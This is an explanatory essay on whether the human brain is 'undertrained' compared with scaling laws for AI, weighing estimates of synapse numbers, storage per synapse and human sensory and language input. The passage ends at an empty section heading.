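# Is the human brain undertrained for its size? Capacity, experience and data efficiency in brains and machines

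## The claim that the brain is undertrained, and its two meanings

An adult human brain has on the order of a hundred trillion synapses, the adjustable junctions between nerve cells, and the amount of experience a person gets while growing up looks small beside that number. Engineers who build artificial neural networks have found that training is most efficient when the amount of data grows with the size of the network. Some researchers therefore ask whether people learn from too little data for brains as large as theirs. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might develop, states that "the brain is severely undertrained" and adds in the same sentence that "humans spend only a small fraction of their time on focussed academic learning".

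The remark supports a larger argument about how much better AI software could become before it meets physical limits. Forethought argues that AI has room to improve just by matching human learning, because training a large AI system uses far more computation than a human lifetime of learning. There is more room still if people are inefficient learners, and the undertrained brain is one reason to think they are. Forethought also argues that people could learn from much better material, and that evolution, as a blind search, probably left the brain's learning algorithm short of the best possible one. Including these reasons, it estimates the total room for improvement at about twelve orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Forethought published the piece on 17 March 2025 as a "rough research note" and warned that it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

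*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) relied on the same reasoning, and in the online discussion of the paper a reader objected to the sentence about the brain. The reader argued that children spend at least 10% of their first decade building a world model, an internal picture of how objects, people and events behave, and that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of this learning. A large improvement in schooling would therefore do little to change the total amount of learning a person needs. A co-author asked whether the reader accepted that learning from the age of five or six could become orders of magnitude more efficient. The co-author also complained that the objection did not really address the "undertrained" point, which was about the number of parameters compared with the number of data points.

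The two were talking about different parts of the same sentence. "Undertrained" is a technical term from the study of neural networks, while the remark about academic learning concerns how people spend their days.

### The vocabulary of training

A parameter is an adjustable number in an artificial network, like the slope or height in the equation of a straight line. A large language model, a network that predicts text, has billions of parameters or more, and training adjusts them gradually to improve its predictions. Researchers often compare a parameter with a synapse, because experience changes the strength of a synapse much as training changes a parameter.

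A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word newspaper article is about a thousand tokens. Loss measures the model's error in predicting the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in ten gives 2.3, and complete certainty gives zero.

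A FLOP, the unit of computation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 2.4. Training a language model takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a network with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from a network's parameters and its training data. Researchers obtain one by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting a curve to the results. A toy version with invented numbers shows how such a law works. Let N be the number of parameters in millions and D the number of tokens in millions, and suppose that

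loss = 1 + 10/√N + 10/√D

The 1 stands for the unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. The term with N is the penalty for a small network, and the term with D is the penalty for little data. Many combinations of the two reach the same loss. These four all reach a loss of 3:

| Parameters (millions) | Tokens (millions) | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 291 | 8.7 × 10¹⁶ |
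| 100 | 100 | 6.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 400 | 44 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | 28 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

The network with 100 million parameters reaches the same loss with the least computation. Researchers call its split between parameters and data compute-optimal, meaning that no other split gives a lower loss for the same computation. The optimal ratio is one token per parameter under the toy law and about twenty under the best-known law for real language models.

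### Undertrained for its size, undertrained in content

A learner is undertrained for its size when it has seen less data than a scaling law recommends for that many parameters. In the toy table, the network with 10 billion parameters fits this description. The label means that a smaller network trained on more data could have performed equally well with less computation. It doesn't imply lower ability, since the network performs exactly as well as the other three.

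The author in the exchange meant "undertrained" in this sense, and a later paper sets out the reasoning behind it. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden treat the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters and count one data point per second over thirty years of life, or about 10⁹ data points. That gives a hundred thousand synapses per data point, whereas under the law for language models there should be more data points than parameters. They think the shortage is biologically plausible because organisms do not live long enough to learn for thousands of years. They also concede that the brain's architecture might follow a completely different law. The figure of one data point per second is a convention, and counting experience another way would change it a great deal.

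A learner is undertrained in content when it has spent little of its available learning time on material that matters for a given skill. Forethought's August paper lists this as a separate shortcoming of human learning. Its example is an expert in machine learning, who spends at most eight hours a day on average in focused study relevant to AI research, and plausibly much less given the hours that went to poetry and history. Whether someone is undertrained in this sense depends on the skill, whereas the ratio of data to synapses is a single number for the whole brain. The same expert may have had little training for AI research and a great deal for walking, speaking and reading faces.

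Davidson and Houlden give each shortcoming its own multiplier, so the distinction affects their calculation. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the two explained that the multipliers came from interviewing various people about possible gains beyond the brain, collecting their guesses about the size of each gain, and having others review the results. The same author called the resulting estimates "especially speculative".

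Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose two networks with a billion parameters each are meant to answer questions in organic chemistry, and a scaling law gives 20 billion tokens as the recommended training data for that size. One network is trained on a billion tokens of chemistry textbooks. It is undertrained for its size because it has had a twentieth of the recommended data, but all of that data was about chemistry. The other is trained on 20 billion tokens of general text, of which 20 million concern chemistry. It has had all the recommended data but is still undertrained in content, because only a thousandth of that data was about chemistry.

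Davidson and Houlden count every second of life as one data point, whatever happens in that second. A student who gave up games, meals and conversation for textbooks would therefore fix the deficit in content without changing the ratio of data to synapses. Only a longer life, a faster intake of data or a smaller brain would change that ratio. Schools can change what people learn but have almost no influence over the ratio, while an AI developer can change both.

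The reader's objection about early childhood has some merit as a point about what people learn. Forethought's "small fraction" covers only academic learning, but a toddler who finds out that cups fall and that people have intentions is acquiring knowledge that later study depends on, so time outside the classroom may be well spent. As the author rightly pointed out, though, this doesn't change the number of data points.

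The appeal to evolution is harder to dismiss. Artificial networks usually begin training with random parameters, and scaling laws describe learners of that kind. A child begins with priors, which are assumptions or knowledge that a learner has before it meets new data. If evolution has supplied good priors, a brain may need much less data than scaling laws imply, and some of the apparent shortage would come from using the wrong law. The reader's claim that evolution had optimised the early years already contained this premise, but the reader did not take the argument this far.

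Another participant thought that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium, so evolution could probably still improve how they learn. The reader agreed about ten-year-olds but not about the first year or two of life, citing comparisons between young children and chimpanzees. The remaining disagreement was about when the valuable learning takes place. The reader placed more of it before age two than the others did, while the other participant pointed to ages two to seven and thirteen to twenty-five.

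### Data efficiency and training efficiency

The fact that people learn a great deal from little data is compatible with the idea that their brains are undertrained. The two seem to conflict only if we don't distinguish between two kinds of efficiency.

Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who can pick out zebras after seeing two pictures is more data-efficient than a program that needs a thousand. Forethought calls today's AI algorithms "very data hungry" in an article on whether a lack of data could hold AI progress back, meaning that they have low data efficiency. Training efficiency measures how little computation the learner needs. If one team reaches a certain loss with 10²⁰ FLOP and another needs 10²¹, the first team's method is ten times as training-efficient, however much text either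 team used.

The two differ because the computation depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. A larger learner can use less data but still need more computation. In the toy table, going from 100 million parameters to 10 billion cuts the data by a factor of more than three, from 100 million tokens to 28 million, but raises the computation 28 times. A commenter on *Large language models aren't trained enough* wrote that larger models generally learn faster per data point. Repetition has a similar effect. A network that reads the same book four times needs no new text after the first reading, but each further pass takes as much computation as the first.

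The claim that the brain is undertrained for its size is about training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden infer that, if the scaling law for language models applied to brains, a model could match the brain's performance with about four or five orders of magnitude less training computation. That model would need far more data than a person gets. The brain could therefore be inefficient in its use of computation but efficient in its use of data, and its large size might be part of the reason it needs less data.

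An animal might benefit from that trade-off. A longer childhood means more chances to die before reproducing, while a larger brain needs more food. If the extra years reduced reproductive success more than the extra tissue did, natural selection would favour a brain with more synapses than is compute-optimal, because selection acts on survival and reproduction rather than on the number of arithmetic operations in a lifetime.

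Making a network larger reduces the data it needs only up to a point, though. In the toy law, a network with unlimited parameters would still need 25 million tokens to reach a loss of 3, a quarter of what the compute-optimal network uses. Real scaling laws of the same form also imply a minimum amount of data. If people turn out to need less data than this minimum, the explanation has to include something besides the number of synapses, such as inherited priors or a better learning algorithm.

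Undertraining in content works differently, because irrelevant material uses up both data and computation. Removing it lets a learner acquire the skill in question with less of both, provided the material really was irrelevant. The dispute about early childhood is over whether a child's early experience is irrelevant to the skills learned later.

### Earlier versions of the comparison

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He traced the adult mind to its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped the state at birth would prove simple, and compared a child's brain to a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as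 much work as teaching a child.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, put numbers to the comparison in a Reddit question-and-answer session in 2014. He said that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so people have many more parameters than data. Davidson and Houlden used the same figures eleven years later, but Hinton drew a different conclusion from them, about how the brain learns. He reasoned that the synapses need about 10⁵ constraints every second, far more than teachers and rewards can supply, so the brain must learn mostly without instruction, from sensory input.

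People began calling the brain "undertrained" after 2022, when researchers at DeepMind published the scaling law associated with their language model Chinchilla. They found that developers had been building networks too large for their training data. Some readers extended the finding to people and concluded that human brains have also had too little data, or at least too little text. If they are right, a machine with far fewer parameters than the brain could match human performance, and people might become more intelligent by taking in much more text. Others replied that biological learning algorithms may be better than artificial ones and follow a more favourable scaling law.

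## How much the brain can store

The calculation behind the "undertrained" claim starts from about 10¹⁴ synapses and treats each one as a parameter. If the brain has fewer synapses, or if a synapse stores less information than a parameter, the apparent shortage of data is smaller. The number of synapses is uncertain by about a factor of ten, and how much each one stores is even harder to estimate.

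### Counting neurons and synapses

Anatomists can count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, staining the nuclei and counting them in small samples. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a reference page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, cites a physical count of 60 to 100 billion neurons.

Synapses are too small and numerous for this method. Researchers instead count them in thin slices under an electron microscope, calculate their density and multiply it by the volume of the tissue. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. AI Impacts found no convincing figures for the rest of the brain, so it scaled this number up. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy, which suggests that the whole brain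 has 1.3 to 2.3 times as many synapses, or 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. The true uncertainty is wider, because AI Impacts had not examined the studies behind the neocortical figure, and textbook figures for the cerebral cortex alone range from 0.6 to 2.4 × 10¹⁴.

A popular estimate of 7 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain probably comes from mistakenly multiplying the neocortical average of 7,000 synapses per neuron by all 100 billion neurons. Most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and these have only a handful of synapses each.

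An informal estimate from machine learning is much lower, at 10 to 30 trillion "effective parameters". The cortex's 16 billion neurons, at an assumed 1,000 synapses each, contribute 16 trillion. The cerebellum has about 70 billion neurons, but at five synapses per granule cell they contribute only 0.35 trillion. Its 15 million Purkinje cells, large neurons with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, add between 0.15 and 1.5 trillion. The cerebellum therefore contributes about a trillion parameters, although it holds four-fifths of the brain's neurons. With other regions included, there are about 20 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, which brings the total to roughly 21 trillion parameters.

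Despite the word "effective", this calculation makes no deduction for noise or any other weakness of synapses. It differs from AI Impacts' figure nearly entirely because it assumes 1,000 synapses per cortical neuron, the bottom of a range that goes up to 10,000. Assuming 7,000 would give about 140 trillion. The higher count is better supported because it is an average from anatomical studies, while 1,000 is a convenient round number.

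### Comparing a synapse with a parameter

A synapse is much less reliable than a parameter, which multiplies its input by the same number every time. When a signal reaches a synapse, the synapse releases its chemical transmitter only some of the time. The receiving side also changes at random. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* describes how fluctuations in the number of receptors can erase what a synapse has stored, so the brain has to use energy to preserve it. This noise makes a synapse less useful than a parameter, at least over short periods.

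Other properties make a synapse count for more when it is compared with a language model's parameter. Dendrites, the branching fibres that receive a neuron's input, may do more than add signals together. If one synapse can block or amplify another on the same branch, its position matters as well as its strength. Synapses also change on several timescales. A burst of activity can strengthen one briefly and learning can alter it for years, whereas a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training.

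The brain can also store information by changing which neurons are connected. In rodents, up to 15% of the spines that carry synapses in sensory cortex turn over each day, and about 5% in motor cortex, according to *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference*. If a new synapse could attach to any of 1,000 neurons, the choice would hold about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* notes that such figures are upper bounds for an ideal observer who can inspect every synapse. A working network has to recover the information through the firing of its neurons.

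One advantage of artificial networks is that they can use the same parameter in many places. Suppose an image-recognition network detects vertical edges with a filter of nine parameters, which it applies at each of 50,000 positions in a picture. Without reusing the filter, it would need 450,000 parameters and would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position. The brain can't copy the strength of one synapse to another, so it needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field.

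The effect may be large. Even on the low count, the visual cortex has about three to five trillion synapses, whereas networks have needed only around 100 million parameters to recognise objects in photographs well. Sharing probably accounts for part of this difference, but the visual cortex also has to handle movement, depth and a continuous stream of images. The number of synapses equivalent to one parameter probably varies from task to task.

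### Bits per synapse

Storage capacity offers a more exact comparison. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Three bits can distinguish 2³ = 8 options, so a synapse with eight distinguishable strengths could store three bits. The number of distinguishable strengths depends on how precisely the brain can set them.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) measured this precision in the rat hippocampus, which helps form new memories. Many synapses there sit on spines, tiny knobs on a dendrite, and stronger synapses have larger spine heads. Occasionally the same axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have then received the same signals, so any difference in the size of their spine heads shows how imprecisely the brain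 sets that size.

The team reconstructed a block of tissue six thousandths of a millimetre across from electron-microscope images and measured 287 complete spines. They then compared 17 pairs of spines with a shared history, including some from two other rats. The two spines in a pair were nearly identical in volume, typically varying by 8.3% around their average.

The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. With a variation of 8.3%, neighbouring sizes have to differ by about 17% for an ideal observer to classify a spine correctly 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. The number of steps of 17% that fit into a factor of 60 is

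log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

and 26 strengths correspond to about 4.7 bits.

Setting a size this precisely takes time, because the synapse has to average over many unreliable signals. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that releases transmitter for half of its signals needs about 145 signals, or two and a half minutes at one signal per second. A synapse that releases it for a tenth of its signals needs about 1,300, or 22 minutes. The estimates include only one source of noise, so the real times are probably longer.

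Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the same tissue and found 24 spine sizes. They put the capacity at 4.1 bits given how often each size occurred, and at 4.59 bits if all sizes were equally common. The older method tended to overestimate the number of sizes because it filled the whole range with evenly spaced sizes, including gaps where there were no spines. It was also sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large spine from another data set raised the older method's count to 39, but the newer method's only from 24 to 25.

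Synapses elsewhere may store less. In *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, Samavat et al. (2022) found only five distinguishable synapse sizes, or about two bits per synapse, in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. Half an hour after stimulation that strengthened the synapses, there were ten sizes, or about three bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses a different method of estimating information and gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals, with only 2.7 to 2.8 for the rat hippocampus. The 4.7-bit figure is therefore near the top of the range, and applying it to the whole human brain requires a further assumption.

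### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure a language model's capacity more directly, by training it on material it can only memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of randomly chosen tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them.

We can measure how much a trained model has stored by how much it shortens a description of the data. Suppose the data are 100 coin flips, which take 100 bits to write down. If the model assigns each correct result a probability of 0.9, a code based on its predictions needs about 15 bits, so the model has stored about 85 bits. Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of random data until the amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

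This figure and the similar one for a synapse measure different things. Morris and colleagues measured how much information a network had stored and could use in its predictions, while Bartol and colleagues measured how many strengths a synapse could have. Nobody knows how much of that range the brain can use. In the artificial networks, a half-precision parameter takes up 16 bits of memory, but the models stored an average of only 3.51 bits in each. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. If the brain could use the same fraction of its synaptic precision as the half-precision models, 4.7 bits per synapse would shrink to about one.

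The measured capacity of artificial networks also depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about two bits per parameter for invented facts, and gives a general range of two to four bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits in each also assumes that the bits add up. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* found that, in one theoretical model of memory, synapses interact, so the information in a group can differ from the total for its individual synapses. New memories can also overwrite old ones. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) studied synapses with a limited number of strengths. When a neuron had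 very many synapses with two strengths each, the stored information grew only with the square root of their number, so four times as many synapses stored twice as much. Below a critical number of synapses per neuron, comparable to the numbers found in biology, storage was about as good as with unlimited strengths.

### A million times more than people remember

At 4.7 bits each, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses could store 9.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 120 terabytes. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer instead estimated how much information an adult retains from experience. His methods gave results of around 10⁹ bits, or about 125 megabytes.

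He relied partly on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could count. Researchers often compared the scores with those of people who had not seen the material, to allow for lucky guesses. Dividing the information retained by the study time gave about two bits per second, whatever the material. At that rate, a person would store somewhat more than 10⁹ bits over a lifetime.

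Merkle thought the estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten. Its weakest part is the extrapolation from a short experiment to a lifetime. *one minute every moment*, a forum post about memory athletes, questions whether memory grows in proportion to study time, because the number and timing of reviews affect how long people remember something.

None of these uncertainties comes close to closing the gap:

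| Synapses | Bits per synapse | Capacity (bits) | Multiple of Landauer's 10⁹ bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 | 2 × 10¹³ | 20,000 |
| 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 | 9.4 × 10¹⁴ | 940,000 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.7 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,500,000 |

Estimates of the brain's capacity have long varied this widely. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Turing's range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and even the low end is ten times Landauer's figure.

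One explanation is that most of the brain's storage is unused, which would fit the claim that the brain is undertrained. But a synapse is never blank, because it always has some strength, which learning changes. Samavat and colleagues found spines spread almost evenly over the 24 sizes, with 89% of the greatest possible variety, so most synapses were not sitting at a single default value. Random sizes could be just as varied, though, so measurements of spine size can't show whether the synapses store anything useful.

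Redundancy must explain some of the gap. Synapses are noisy and neurons die, so a brain that kept each memory in only a few synapses would soon lose it. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* takes five to ten bits per synapse and divides by ten to allow for redundancy. The factor of ten is a plausible guess, and the brain might need much more. But redundancy could explain the whole gap only if the brain used nearly a million times the minimum storage. Averaging a million independent copies would reduce random error by a factor of a thousand, and human memory seems far less reliable than that.

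The two estimates also measure different things, which is probably the most important reason for the gap. Landauer counted what people could recall or recognise from particular texts, pictures and sounds. This leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, as Merkle notes, and it also leaves out most of what people need to see a scene or understand a sentence. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) criticised Landauer's estimate, and Landauer (1988) titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

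Morris and colleagues found that language models trained on real text memorise particular examples until their capacity is full. With more data, they store less about each example and more about general patterns. A test of such a model's memory for particular documents would therefore miss much of what it had learned, including grammar.

Nobody has measured how many bits a person's skills and perceptual knowledge take up, so we don't know how much of the difference each explanation accounts for. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a person could learn a million times as much. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain's capacity is so much larger than its store of memories.

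### Evidence for spare capacity

If much of the brain were unused, people should be able to lose a large part of it without great harm. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a cerebral hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy, and many of these children go on to talk, walk and attend school. Dorit Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had the operation as children and found the usual functional networks in the remaining hemisphere. Michael Granovetter and colleagues (2022) tested about forty patients on recognising words and faces. The patients averaged above 80% accuracy but did worse than people with two hemispheres.

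These outcomes are remarkable, but patients usually lose half of their field of vision and much of the use of one hand. The removed hemisphere was often working badly before the operation, so some of its functions may already have moved to the other side. More importantly, removing a hemisphere cuts capacity by a factor of about two, whereas the claim that the brain is undertrained concerns a shortage of data of several orders of magnitude. Good recovery suggests that a child can manage with half the usual number of synapses, but it does not show that a child could manage with a thousandth.

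Ordinary development involves a loss of similar size. AI Impacts quotes an estimate that a three-year-old has about 10¹⁵ synapses and an adult has between 1 and 5 × 10¹⁴. People therefore lose at least half of their synapses over years in which they learn a great deal. Young children may have many more synapses than they need. However, the choice of which synapses to keep can itself store information, so losing some may be part of how the brain learns.

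Comparisons between healthy people provide little evidence about spare capacity. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence-test scores. Differences in volume therefore account for about 6% of the variation in scores. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger would score about 3.6 IQ points higher on average.

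Healthy adult brains vary too little in size for the weak correlation to be good evidence that extra brain tissue is of little use. One standard deviation is only about a tenth of the average volume. In the toy scaling law from the previous section, giving the compute-optimal network 10% more parameters lowers its loss only from 3 to 2.95, even though that network has no surplus parameters. We would therefore expect a slightly larger brain to bring a small benefit whether or not the brain has capacity to spare. Volume is also an imperfect guide to the number of synapses.

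Exceptional feats of memory can involve far less information than Landauer thought an ordinary adult retains. In 2015 Rajveer Meena recited 70,000 digits of pi from memory. A random decimal digit contains about 3.3 bits, so the sequence contains about 230,000 bits, roughly a four-thousandth of Landauer's estimate. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a person would take in that much in about 32 hours. The comparison is rough, because reciting digits in order is much harder than recognising a picture, but it suggests that the feat was difficult more because of the kind of material than the amount of information.

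Training in technique explains much of this kind of performance. McDermott and Roediger begin *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* with a demonstration in which the memory athlete Simon Reinhard memorised increasingly long series of digits before an audience. They explain that mnemonic systems known since ancient Greece can greatly improve memory. In the best known, the method of loci, people imagine the items they want to remember at places along a familiar route. Memory athletes therefore show that most people could remember far more digits than they do by linking them to places and images that the brain already stores well.

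## How much data a person takes in

Estimates of how much data a person takes in differ by more than a factor of a hundred million, compared with about a factor of ten for estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain. The data estimates vary so widely because some researchers count only language, while others count every signal from the eyes, ears and skin.

### Words heard and read

Language is the easiest kind of experience to compare with a language model's training data. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) extrapolates from samples of what children hear to estimate that a child in a talkative environment hears about a million words a month, which comes to 60 million by the age of five and a little over 200 million by twenty. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly ten million words a year, so a keen reader could reach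 400 million by twenty.

Children in environments with little language hear about 100,000 words a month. If they don't read, they reach about 6 million words by age five and 30 million by age twenty. Frank points out that even a child who hears much less language than others can learn the rules of a new board game at school, so flexible reasoning doesn't seem to require the larger amount of language.

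The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He assumed that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour and concluded that they take in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. With sixteen waking hours a day, his rate comes to 960,000 words a month, almost the same as Frank's figure for a talkative environment. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of 100 million words by age 13, with a plausible range of 50 to 200 million.

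Patel puts the training data of the leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, up to a million times what a person gets. A person could not close this gap by reading more. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would finish about 10.5 billion words, or 14 billion tokens. The bottom of Patel's range, ten trillion tokens, is about 700 times as much.

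### Adding the senses

People also see, hear and touch a great deal that nobody puts into words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that this makes a child's experience much larger than a language model's. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he took a four-year-old to have been awake for 16,000 hours and the optic nerve to carry about 20 megabytes per second, so that

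16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

For the model he assumed 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person would need 170,000 years to read that much text at eight hours a day, yet the child had received fifty times as much data through the eyes.

LeCun later changed both numbers. At a conference in Paris in 2026, he put all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. This eliminated the child's fiftyfold lead, mostly because his estimate of visual input was ten times lower.

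*Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a much higher total because it counts signals at the sense organs. The eyes' 130 million light-sensitive cells, each sending ten one-bit signals a second, produce 1.3 gigabits per second, or 153 petabytes (about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ bytes) over thirty years. Touch adds about 5 petabytes, and hearing, smell and taste together add less than 0.2. At five bytes per token, the total is about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ tokens. The author offered this as a high estimate, and it includes hours spent asleep.

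Commenters replied that most of these signals never leave the eye. The author then recalculated for vision alone, using ten megabits per second for the optic nerve and deducting 30% for sleep, and got 157 trillion tokens.

Some estimates are lower even though they include all the senses. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) puts the brain's input at 474 kilobits per second and concludes that a three-year-old has probably had as much data as Llama 65B, a Meta language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Patel estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for language and the senses together, from birth to adulthood. A hundred billion tokens would be about 260 per waking second.

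The table converts these figures to tokens, at three quarters of a word or five bytes each:

| Input | Up to age | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Words, Frank's lower bound | 20 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Words, *Reading Without a Reader* | 13 | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| Words, Patel | 18 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Words, Frank's upper bound | 20 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Constant reading | 80 years in total | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Language and senses, Patel | 18 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹² |
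| All senses at 474 kilobits per second | 3 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Vision, LeCun in 2026 | 4 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Vision, LessWrong recalculation | 30 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision, LeCun in 2024 | 4 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| All senses, LessWrong post | 30 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |

Patel's count of words and the LessWrong post's count of sensory signals differ by about eight orders of magnitude. Age explains little of this, since a thirty-year-old has lived less than eight times as long as a four-year-old. Most of the difference comes from where the input is measured. Counting signals at the optic nerve instead of at the light-sensitive cells reduces the total by a factor of about 200. Counting only a condensed description of what a person sees, as Patel seems to do, reduces it by another factor of a thousand or more. Counting only language reduces it by a further factor of about 500.

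### From the eye to a decision

Some of these reductions happen in the nervous system itself. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that a single cone, the type of cell that provides colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye could transmit 1.6 gigabits per second. But only about a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If strong stimulation makes each fibre fire 50 times a second, and each firing carries two bits, the optic nerve can carry at most 100 megabits per second.

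Measured rates are lower than LeCun's 20 megabytes (160 megabits) per second. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives averages of 21 and 13 bits per second for two groups of output cells in the guinea pig retina, and only two or three for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light. At these rates, a million fibres would carry between about two and twenty megabits per second. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an estimate of about ten megabits per second for the human retina, scaled up from the guinea pig. LeCun's figure is therefore too high for ordinary seeing. His later total implies about 14 megabits per second, which fits the measurements much better.

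The signal may shrink again before it reaches the cortex. *The restless brain* gives rough figures of 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina, 10⁶ leaving it and 10⁴ reaching the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. At 10⁴ bits per second, a person would take in about 95 billion tokens by adulthood, which is within Patel's range. At the same rate, a four-year-old's visual cortex would have received less than a ten-thousandth of the 10¹⁵ bytes that LeCun said had reached it.

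Zheng and Meister estimate that the human senses gather about 10⁹ bits per second, whereas human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. Their simplest example is a fast typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is predictable to someone who knows the language, so each character carries only about one bit and the typist transmits about ten bits per second.

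The rate is similar when no movement is involved. In 2018 the record holder in Speed Cards, a memory sport, studied a shuffled pack for 12.74 seconds and recalled its order after a five-minute wait. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the record holder took in about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's other examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

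These figures count only what makes a difference to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that hitting a different key counts as information, but hitting the same key harder does not. Xie and Alanwar cite an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, and that this unconscious control accounts for most of the information a person processes. For instance, a tennis player chooses where to aim a shot, while the nervous system makes many small corrections to balance and grip.

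Zheng and Meister use their rate of ten bits per second to calculate an upper limit on how much a person can learn. A century of experience without sleep comes to about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. This is thirty times Landauer's estimate of what people remember, but far below any count of sensory input.

The limit holds only if people can't learn much without noticing. Zheng and Meister defend this assumption with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw only lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself in response. Narrowing the possible angles from 180 degrees to 40 conveys

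log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits

Since the same statistics hold everywhere in the visual field, the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each part. This argument works well for simple properties such as the angles of lines, but it is less convincing for faces, voices and familiar streets, which a few numbers can't describe and which people often learn without trying.

### How much of the input is new

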